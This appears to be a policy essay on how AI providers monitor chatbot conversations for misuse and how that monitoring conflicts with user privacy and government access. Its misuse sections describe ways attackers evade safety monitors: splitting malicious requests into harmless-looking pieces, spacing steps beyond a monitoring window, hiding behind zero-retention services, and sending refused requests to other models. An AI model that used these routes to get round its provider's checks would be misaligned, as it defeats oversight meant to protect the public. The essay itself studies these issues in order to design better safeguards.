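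The bank can cut off access by disabling the key. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* warns that Anthropic can't recover data encrypted under a deleted or disabled key. Until the bank disables the key, though, Anthropic's software can unlock the text without approval from anyone at the bank. The key protects the bank well against theft of the stored files and lets it leave the service without relying on Anthropic to delete them, but it protects the bank less well against a government order to Anthropic.

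With customer-managed keys, the customer's cloud logs can also record each time Anthropic uses the key, though on Google Cloud the customer has to turn those logs on. The logs might reveal that Anthropic had decrypted old conversations to answer a secret warrant, but this could go unnoticed because routine monitoring uses the same key. Adding a key does not protect older chats and other existing data, which stay under Anthropic's own key.

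### Running the monitor in sealed hardware

Confidential computing could reduce the need to trust the provider. A processor built for it encrypts a program's memory, so the server's owner can't read the data even while the program is using it. The processor also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, a step called remote attestation. The user's device can compare the fingerprint with a published list and send data only if it finds a match.

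Apple has used a similar approach since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones. It publishes its server software so that outside researchers can inspect it. An AI company could run its safety monitor inside the same protected environment as the chatbot and send out only its alerts.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates seem especially difficult. A provider may need to change its classifiers quickly during an attack, but users can trust the new version only if someone outside the company has inspected it. Publishing the classifiers would also help attackers evade them. The provider could show them to independent auditors instead, but users would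 then have to trust the auditors.

Speed is less of an obstacle. In 2024, Phala Network, a confidential computing company, tested Nvidia's H100 chips and found that protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown almost disappeared with larger models and longer texts. These tests measured ordinary chatbot answers, so they don't show how much protection would slow a search for patterns in a month of traffic.

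Attackers can break the hardware's protections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with protected Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most hackers lack, but the company that runs the data centre has it, and a government might order that company to help.

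### Keeping chats on the device, or studying them in groups

If a model runs entirely on the user's phone, the provider has no conversation to hand over. Phones can run small models, but the strongest ones need far more computing power. A provider could instead answer each prompt on its servers, delete it there, and keep the chat history only on the phone. This would be the closest equivalent to what Google did with Location History. The provider would lose the history it needs to detect slow attacks. The phone could check for them instead, but a determined attacker could disable that check.

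Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio in December 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read individual chats. A model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups that represent too few users, and a final automated check looks for anything that could identify someone. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial chats whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

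Clio has also caught misuse that was invisible in single conversations. In 2024 it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts, so its staff could evidently trace a suspicious group of conversations back to the users behind it. However, Clio is likely to miss a lone user planning an attack, because it discards small groups to protect privacy.

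Clio changes little about government access. It limits what the provider's staff read, but it works on conversations that the provider has stored, and the government can still obtain those with a warrant.

### Testing the designs against five demands

Suppose Martin Hale threatened his former manager in a conversation with a chatbot that his employer provided, and a detective wants the conversation. Her access depends on the monitoring system's design and the kind of order she obtains. In the table, "customer" means the business, or the user if no business is involved.

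| Design | Warrant to the provider | Warrant to the customer | Order to record future traffic | Order to change the software | Request for signals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps text for 30 days | Text | Anything the customer saved | Text | Rarely needed | Flags and scores |
| ZDR with no stored copy | No past text | Anything the customer saved | Text | Could make the provider start storing text | Classifier results, if the provider keeps them |
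| Provider's storage, customer's key | Possibly text, while the provider can use the key | Text | Text | Could copy text before encryption | Labels or scores the provider keeps |
| Customer's storage (EFS and OpenAI's ZDR version) | Probably no text, but untested | Stored text and alerts | Text | Could give the monitor a new target | Type and severity at OpenAI; unclear at Anthropic |
| Sealed hardware, no stored copy | No past text | Anything on the user's device | No text without a software change | Could work, but outsiders might notice | Whatever the monitor sends out |
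| Model and history on the device | Nothing | Text on the device | Nothing without a software change | Could alter the app | Nothing, unless the app reports back |
| Clio on stored chats | Text from the underlying archive | Anything the customer saved | Text | Could stop it removing identities | Descriptions of groups |

#### A warrant to the provider

The detective first has to find out which company holds the text. For the Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon stores and processes retained conversations and does not share them with Anthropic. Google says customers must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the retained data stay in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software reads the data there, but the detective might need to ask both companies.

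If Hale's employer keeps the text in its own storage, Anthropic can reply that it has none. She might answer that Anthropic still controls the text because its software can read it there. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) applies to data that a covered provider controls, and some courts count the practical ability to obtain data as control. Anthropic's better argument is that permission to run a safety check does not include taking the files for another purpose. No court has decided this. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raised the same question about civil lawsuits, and the companies had not addressed it at the time.

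The argument for disclosure is stronger when the provider stores the text and needs only the customer's key to read it. A company that routinely decrypts the text would have difficulty convincing a judge that it can't. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the key, but its software must be able to use it, so the main question would be whether a warrant can make OpenAI use that software to produce the text.

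#### A warrant to the customer

Going to Hale's employer is much simpler. The employer has the conversations and the key, so its staff can read both sides. It may be free to hand over the chats without a warrant, because the SCA's ban on voluntary disclosure covers services offered to the public, which an employer's internal chatbot usually isn't. An employee also has a weaker privacy claim on a work system, especially if the company has told staff that it monitors their use.

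These systems therefore protect the business better than they protect its employees. They can also create an archive that ordinary ZDR would not. If a bank's 50,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day, 30 days of storage holds 30 million prompts. Some businesses already keep that many for their own purposes, but others would store them only because the safety system requires it. Safety Cases add another record, and a company that copies them into its security software may keep them long after it has deleted the chats.

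The employer at least has lawyers and a reason to resist a broad demand. A business customer can also learn about an investigation before its data leave its control, unless a gag order prevents the provider from telling it about an earlier request.

#### An order to record what comes next

Storing text elsewhere doesn't protect against an order to copy new messages as they arrive. In most of these designs, the provider's server has to handle the prompt in readable form while the model answers, so it could save a copy. In 2020, a German court ordered the encrypted email company Tutanota to let investigators read new unencrypted messages arriving in one account, even though the company normally encrypted them on arrival and could not read its users' stored mail.

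In the United States, a wiretap order can require a company to help intercept communications. It is harder to get than an ordinary warrant, because police must also show that other methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous. The company's duty to help has limits. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the FBI could not make a company turn its in-car emergency system into a listening device, because this stopped the system from working properly for the driver. That ruling would help a chatbot company less, because the company could copy a prompt without disrupting the answer.

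It is unclear whether American wiretap law treats a prompt to a chatbot as a communication that someone can intercept. Section 702 might provide another route if the user is a foreigner abroad. A future-traffic order at least covers a limited group of people from a particular date onward, so it can't recover conversations that no longer exist.

#### An order to change the software

Sealed hardware and on-device processing can withstand an order to copy traffic only as long as nobody changes the software. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into the iPhone of an attacker in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that the government could not force it to weaken its product. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

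An AI company with an automated monitor may be in a weaker position than Apple was. Apple could say that it would have to build a new tool, but the AI company already has software that reads every customer's conversations and updates what it looks for. A government could ask the company to search for a phrase from a known prompt, or for discussion of a planned protest. This might require little new code, but the intrusion would be enormous. The most serious weakness of monitoring that only software can read is that the provider can still search the text after moving it out of its own storage.

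Public attestation helps because changing the program changes its fingerprint. Researchers could notice an unexplained change, and a user's device could refuse to connect. That protection disappears if the company can alter a secret list of search terms without changing the fingerprint, so auditors must inspect the list too. An order could also target the app on the user's phone, which handles every prompt before encryption. Such orders are a practical concern because Britain has powers to demand technical changes, and Canada will too if Bill C-22 becomes law.

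#### A request for the signals

Providers are more likely to keep alerts than any other part of the system. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even under its ordinary ZDR agreements. Under OpenAI's new system, the company will still have information on the type and severity of suspicious activity. It is unclear whether Anthropic keeps its own copy of each Safety Case.

A label such as "cyberattack, high severity" reveals far less than a conversation. But if the label is attached to a business customer, investigators know where to send their next demand. If it also includes a user's ID, they know whose chats to ask for. A request for every customer flagged for cyberattacks would be a search by category, with the same problems as a search for every user flagged for weapons.

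A provider that can't read the text also can't explain a label, so it couldn't tell the detective that Hale was writing a novel. Providers should therefore require a warrant for these labels, delete them soon after deciding what to do about the account, and direct investigators to the customer for context.

### What investigators lose

This privacy prevents providers from checking their own alerts. With access to the conversations, a human reviewer could see that a supposed attack was an authorised security test, and the company could use that mistake to improve its classifier. Pogorelec notes that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic does not use the conversations to train its models or classifiers. The company will have to rely on customers to report false alarms. Customers have good reason to report the annoying ones, but they are unlikely to report attacks that the monitor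 missed.

The customer also has to review the alerts. A large bank has a security team that can read them at night, but a small software firm may leave them unread for weeks. As Help Net Security points out, Anthropic did not say at launch how long a period its monitor would analyse at once. If the period is 30 days, an attacker could try to avoid detection by leaving more than 30 days between steps.

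Some attacks also involve more than one company. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. An attacker who spreads requests across several stolen business accounts would leave only part of the evidence in each customer's storage. Anthropic says its system can connect activity across accounts, but it is unclear whether that includes accounts belonging to different companies. Comparing anonymous fingerprints of requests might help, but it would create another central database.

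In the worst case, the customer is the attacker. Someone could set up a company, get access to a powerful model and receive alerts showing which of their activities looked suspicious. The provider's real-time checks would still block some requests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic limit these systems to eligible customers. OpenAI's design handles the remaining risk better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can close the account. If Anthropic has no equivalent signal, it should add one for the most severe cases, even though governments could then request it.

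Referrals to the police also become harder. Suppose a counselling app uses a provider's model under one of these systems, and a teenager describes a plan to attack a school. The provider might see a label for violence but could not judge whether the danger was real. The app's staff would have to read the chat and decide whether to call the police. Providers should ask who will read urgent alerts before giving a customer this level of privacy, particularly if the customer's users are children.

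OpenAI makes an exception to ZDR for suspected child sexual abuse images, which its staff review. Amazon may also store and review flagged images on Bedrock. The case for the exception is strong because reviewers can prevent false accusations in the reports that federal law requires. But it also gives the system a way to send customers' content to the provider's staff. Governments may ask companies to use the same route for other material, such as terrorist propaganda, so companies should publish what it covers and have auditors check that it carries nothing else.

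### Why ordinary accounts are harder

These systems are for businesses. Axios reports that OpenAI's will not cover users of the free or paid consumer versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's June rule did not change consumer accounts because the company already kept their conversations. The new designs therefore do not benefit most of the people whose private conversations are in these archives.

Storage is the easier part to extend. A provider could encrypt each person's saved chats with a key that stays on their devices. Proton, a Swiss email company, does something like this for the saved history of its chatbot, Lumo. Users would need a way to recover their chats after losing a phone, such as a recovery code, and those who forgot the code might lose years of conversations. Features such as memory would have to work on the device or inside sealed hardware.

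Deciding who reviews a flag is much harder. A bank's security team can investigate an employee whose conversation is flagged, but with a private account, an alert sent only to the customer would go to the suspect. Either someone else must be able to read at least some flagged conversations, or the provider must give up on detecting anything that requires human judgment.

Apple tried to solve a similar problem in 2021. It planned to have iPhones compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud. Apple would have been able to open the matching photos only after an account reached about 30 matches. Critics warned that governments could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A chatbot version would be harder to defend, since violence classifiers are much less reliable than image matching.

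A workable compromise would be to encrypt the ordinary archive with users' own keys, run the monitor in sealed hardware, and release a conversation to the provider's reviewers only after the monitor raises a serious flag. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million chats a day, the provider could read the 73 million flagged chats instead of an archive of about 55 billion. Police could still get a warrant for the flagged chats, which are the most sensitive, but they could no longer search everyone's history for a particular sentence unless they forced the provider to change the monitor.

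The compromise would work only if the provider set a high threshold for releasing conversations to reviewers. If it released every conversation that mentioned violence, sex or drugs, encryption would protect mostly mundane chats, such as those about recipes and homework, and reviewers could still read the rest. The provider should therefore publish how many conversations it releases, let outside auditors test the monitor, and tell users afterwards when a reviewer has read one of their chats and found nothing wrong.

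## Weighing the safety gained against the surveillance made possible

Any system that lets reviewers open flagged chats also keeps chats that a government can demand. Whether that risk is worth accepting depends first on what monitoring catches. By early 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found little worse than advertising spam, but the misuse companies have reported since is far more serious.

### What monitoring has caught

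Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because it knew enough about them to study their methods. About two-thirds used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 used it for the harder job of moving through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

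Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A group that appears to work for the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, and its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. A Chinese studio ran dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas posed as humans and talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Two units linked to Iranian security agencies used 16 accounts to build tools for identifying and profiling Iranians.

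Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case, a scam network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young Indonesian men. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes influence operations by two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that posted about electricity prices and tariffs. Most of the posts attracted little or no visible engagement.

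These figures are counts of accounts and networks, not of attacks prevented, and the companies choose which cases to publish. A ban can also come too late. One consultant used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models and still works. A group in Yemen that was developing guided missiles had already built simulation software that does not need Claude. Late discoveries are still of some use, because Anthropic uses them to improve its classifiers and shares some of them with governments and other companies.

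### Which cases needed stored history

Real-time blocking does not require an archive, because a classifier can check a request and stop the answer if necessary, and the provider can then delete the text. The table compares what these checks achieved with what investigators learned from a wider view. The last case comes from Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) and the others from Anthropic's September report.

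| Case | What real-time checks did | What the wider view added |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily | Blocked every related exchange | A platform that gave dozens of researchers, some with military links, access from countries Anthropic does not serve |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Weeks of planning by someone who was hiding their location |
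| Grant application on viruses related to smallpox | Did not block it | A reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers |
| Redesigning toxins | Let most of it through | Instructions to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |
| Iranian spyware and phishing pages | Refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests | The same work, divided into harmless-looking pieces |
| Dating apps | Almost never interrupted the personas | The deception, which no single exchange revealed |
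| Campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister | Refused to help plan it | Status reports on a much larger operation, which the user asked ChatGPT to edit |

Blocking alone would have denied the chikungunya researchers Claude's help with their grant application and limited what the bird flu researcher got, but it would have done almost nothing about the dating apps. It would also have left the chikungunya platform undiscovered. The platform used a zero data retention service to hide its content, and Anthropic learned how it worked because the platform's developers also used Claude through ordinary accounts. This is the best public evidence for keeping some history. OpenAI takes a similar view of detection, saying in a report quoted by Gizmodo that it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

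But a wider view does not always require old conversations. Anthropic finds many fake accounts through metadata and irregular activity. Alibaba, for example, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning. Other leads come from outside the company, including intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page.

The cases also support a fairly short retention period. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, the smallpox-related application took about an hour, and the dating-app figures cover two weeks. Weapons projects can last longer, so a few months of history might sometimes help. None of these cases shows that a provider needs to keep everyone's flagged text for two years. A provider can recognise a returning group by keeping technical traces, such as server addresses,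 instead of conversations.

A longer archive at one company would still show only part of these operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind them may use different models for different steps. The chikungunya platform's developers did this deliberately, sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Searching past logs also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

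### How people behave when they learn about surveillance

The main harm of surveillance that researchers have tried to measure is the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how the NSA collected data from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the subjects from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney reports a drop of 19.5%, though his averages give 19%.

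Wikipedia traffic might have been falling anyway, so he also fitted a statistical model that separates the existing trend from any sudden change in June 2013 and any later change in the trend. He estimated a sudden drop of 995,085 views a month, about a third of May's total, and found no significant change in the trend afterward.

The timing makes a chilling effect plausible, but Penney had no true control group, because the news reached everyone at once. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with events, which he tried to allow for by comparing the articles with others on security and with Wikipedia's most popular pages. His data count page views, so they can't show how many people stayed away. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very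 likely).

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) found a smaller effect on Google searches. The study followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners. Almost 6,000 online workers rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend. After the leaks, Google's index of search volume fell by roughly 10% for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally embarrassing subjects.

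Google's index shows a term's relative popularity, so Marthews and Tucker could not say how many searches people had given up. Users switching to more private search engines can explain little of the fall, since DuckDuckGo, one of the best known, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

Other studies found weaker or shorter effects. Penney cites Sören Preibusch, who found in data from Microsoft's Bing that people's new privacy habits "faded quickly". Penney also cites a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, who found little evidence that the risk of embarrassing exposure online changed people's behaviour. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 25% of Americans who knew about the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, and 17% had changed how they used search engines. People may misreport their habits,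 but this result fits the traffic data reasonably well. Publicity about surveillance seems to make a minority of people avoid some lawful subjects, though it is unclear for how long.

### What this suggests about chatbots

Researchers have not measured the same effect among chatbot users. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered their conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with it. This suggests that many people confide in chatbots despite concerns about privacy.

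People become more careful when a warning appears as they type. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a panel that pointed out private details, and users responded by withholding, faking or generalising them. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said a similar panel had made them more cautious. One had started removing personal data from emails before asking ChatGPT to summarise them. That seems beneficial, since he could still get the summary. These studies did not test for harmful caution, such as no longer asking how to leave a violent partner.

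Many people may be relaxed about their AI chats because they don't know who can read them. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that only 25% of respondents knew that the government can subpoena AI chats. PPC Land (2026) reports that the survey covered 1,944 American adults and that about a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and ran the survey itself, so its figures need some caution. Still, low awareness would explain why a chilling effect has not appeared yet. The NSA had been collecting data from some companies for years before 2013, but people's searches changed only when the public found out. One widely reported arrest based on an innocent person's chats might change how people use chatbots in the same way.

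### When data serve a new purpose

The evidence is firmer that companies and governments find new uses for stored data. Police began using Google's Location History to find suspects, and Pfefferkorn notes that geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received. The FBI used data from a foreign intelligence programme to look up protesters and political donors. The 20 million ChatGPT chats that OpenAI had to give to news organisations may include some from users who wanted help with an essay or a rash.

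AI companies have also reused conversations to train competing models. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the answers. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors after apps that connected people to Claude had saved and sold them.

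In one of these cases, a user who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot secretly passed the request to Claude. Anthropic's investigators found the request, judged that the user probably had links to the Chinese military, and published a description of the case. The discovery was valuable, but the person on camera could hardly have expected an American company to receive the footage.

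Monitoring can acquire a second purpose. Anthropic writes that AI companies now see threats that governments can't, and that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" with defensive value. Companies have good reason to warn the authorities about a dangerous virus. But these disclosures have also turned a system built to enforce a company's rules into a source of intelligence about foreign laboratories, and intelligence agencies will probably want more.

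The worst fears about safety logs are that a government will demand a list of everyone a classifier flagged, or search an AI company's archive for dissidents. No public case shows either. Secret orders could hide such a case, so the fear is reasonable, but it is still a prediction. The greatest benefit claimed for monitoring, preventing a biological attack, is also a prediction. Anthropic says its biology cases are not evidence of imminent threats, and nobody has shown that monitoring prevented an attack. The evidence does show that monitoring exposes serious crime and espionage, that publicity about surveillance changes some people's behaviour, and that once data are stored, more parties seek to use them.

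### Whether to keep conversations, delete them or restrict access

Anthropic has made the fullest case for keeping the logs, which is that some misuse shows up only across many sessions and accounts. The argument is especially strong in biology. The same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a skilled adversary will make each request look like medicine. Investigators may recognise the danger only when they see who is asking, where the work will take place and what the person has tried to hide. If stored history, which can't be recovered once deleted, gave them even a small chance of stopping a pandemic, the lives saved could justify a considerable loss of privacy.

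EFF expects police and litigants to eventually seek any large store of user data. It therefore wants AI companies to minimise what the police can reach, fight bulk demands in court and warn users before disclosing anything. Unlike any legal safeguard, deletion still works if a judge misreads the law, a new chief executive weakens the company's policy, or voters elect a government that wants to punish its critics. Jackie O'Neil, in an essay on geofence warrants that Pfefferkorn quotes, points out that police depend on companies for geofence searches unless a law requires the companies to retain or organise the data.

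Anthropic could answer that immediate deletion also protects people who misuse AI. The people running the chikungunya platform chose a service with zero data retention to get that protection. A warrant, the safeguard EFF prefers, would not have helped, because police can't seek one for a platform that nobody has noticed.

EFF's supporters can reasonably reply that this argument has no limit. If a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is enough, it justifies keeping every conversation forever, since any of them might turn out to matter. The argument also depends on discovery leading to prevention, but after Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator was back within days. The archive would cover hundreds of millions of ordinary people, while the most capable groups would lose some time and a few accounts.

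A third group would let software monitor conversations but use law and engineering to restrict who can read them. OpenAI takes this approach for business customers with Private Safety Processing. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Theodore Christakis compares five chatbots and looks for constraints on how companies handle what users tell them. He observes that people describe acute distress to systems that lack "anything resembling professional secrecy". Pell and Salgado's proposal for a single warrant rule would add a legal barrier. On this view, detection and privacy conflict less than they appear to, because software can compare a month of requests without letting anyone read them.

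Both of the other camps can find weaknesses in this. A government could order the company to change what the software looks for, and a future legislature can repeal a warrant rule. Abdalla reports that companies, academics and civil society groups raised a similar caution in a November 2026 discussion, noting that the protection depends on how a company implements the technology. Supporters of retention can add that an alert may go to the wrong person. If the customer is a reseller that hides its users, it is unlikely to investigate itself.

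Restricting access still seems the best default. It only has to be better than an archive that staff can open and police can demand in readable form. A provider can also delete logs quickly, so that an order to change the software would expose only a few weeks of text. However, the new systems are too recent for anyone to know how much misuse they miss, and a missed case would be far worse for some harms than for others.

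### Six questions to ask about a monitoring system

A provider, regulator or judge can use the following questions to assess each type of monitoring separately.

1. Is the harm grave? The answer depends on how many people it could hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could repair the damage. Child abuse and mass violence clearly qualify, while advertising spam does not.
2. Is storage necessary? The provider should be able to point to cases that it caught from stored conversations and would have missed with real-time checks and account data.
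3. Is the retention period tied to the harm? The provider's own records should show how old conversations usually are when investigators need them.
4. Who can read the records? The answer should cover reviewers, customers and other companies, as well as the legal process that each government must use.
5. Who is told? Users need to know in advance that someone may read their chats. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that only Gemini displays a prominent warning in its consumer interface. Users should also hear afterwards if a reviewer read their chats and found nothing wrong.
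6. Who audits the system? The auditors should be independent and able to examine missed cases as well as successes.

The first two questions determine whether the provider should store anything. If the harm is minor, or real-time checks catch it just as well, the provider should delete the text, even with a good audit. The other four questions determine what conditions should apply to the text it keeps.

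A model's flags are hard to audit. Just Security, discussing intelligence agencies' use of AI, points out that if a model flags someone who never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something stopped the person. Auditors can partly get around this by planting invented conversations that they know should or shouldn't be flagged. They can also compare the access log with the provider's rules to see who opened which chats and why.

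### Applying the test to bioweapons and self-harm

| Question | Bioweapon detection | Self-harm detection |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm grave? | Yes, possibly for millions of people | Yes, for the user |
| Is storage necessary? | Yes, when each request looks legitimate by itself | Usually only a short note |
| What period fits the harm? | Weeks, or longer for an open investigation | Days or weeks |
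| Who should be able to read the records? | A few specialists, and police with a warrant or in an emergency | Nobody by default, with an exception when a life is in immediate danger |
| Who should be told? | Every user in advance, and suspects after the investigation | The user, immediately |
| Who should audit? | Independent biosecurity experts | Independent clinicians |

The bird flu case shows why biology passes the first question. The family of viruses involved has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between humans, and the researcher planned to introduce mutations linked to airborne transmission. On the second question, Anthropic's classifiers worked well against the dangers they were designed to recognise. They did not stop the toxin research, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons and because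 the same work could produce painkillers.

Even so, storage for this purpose does not have to cover everyone equally. Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological help can be provided safely only through programmes for trusted users, combined with some data retention. If only verified researchers could get that help, the provider could keep their logs with their knowledge and delete most other people's chats, such as a student's questions about photosynthesis, much sooner.

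The provider also needs to be careful about whom it reports. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its cases intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. A second expert should therefore review the evidence before the provider names a scientist to any government. It makes sense to delay telling the suspect, who could otherwise destroy evidence or move to another model.

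Self-harm is at least as serious a problem, since suicide kills far more people every year than biological weapons do. The answers differ because the person in danger is the one typing, so the provider can often help by responding well at that moment. Someone in crisis is also unlikely to spread requests over dozens of fake accounts, which removes the main reason for keeping a long history. Because there is no investigation to protect, the system can openly tell the user what it noticed and offer a crisis line.

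Some memory helps, as OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries suggested, but a provider could store such short summaries on the user's device. New York's and California's rules for users in crisis do not seem to depend on keeping transcripts.

A chilling effect would also do more damage to conversations about suicide than to those about virology. A virologist who dislikes monitoring can consult colleagues or join a programme for verified users. Someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts may have told only the chatbot, and fear of a permanent record could stop them from talking to it. If a provider kept self-harm scores for seven years, as Anthropic may do with the scores of flagged chats, it would have a record of a person's crisis long after they had recovered, and a lawyer in a custody dispute might ask for it.

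There are two difficult exceptions. If a user says he has just taken an overdose, someone may need to read the conversation and call an ambulance, and the risk to his life justifies that. If he says he will kill his children and then himself, the provider should treat this as a threat to others.

Bereaved families may also want to know what a chatbot told someone before he died. This is a serious argument for keeping records, especially when the chatbot may have contributed to the death. But most users leave their chat history saved in their accounts, and it will often contain the answer. A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve the relevant chats. Families would therefore lose evidence mainly when the person had chosen to delete it, and a provider should normally respect that choice.
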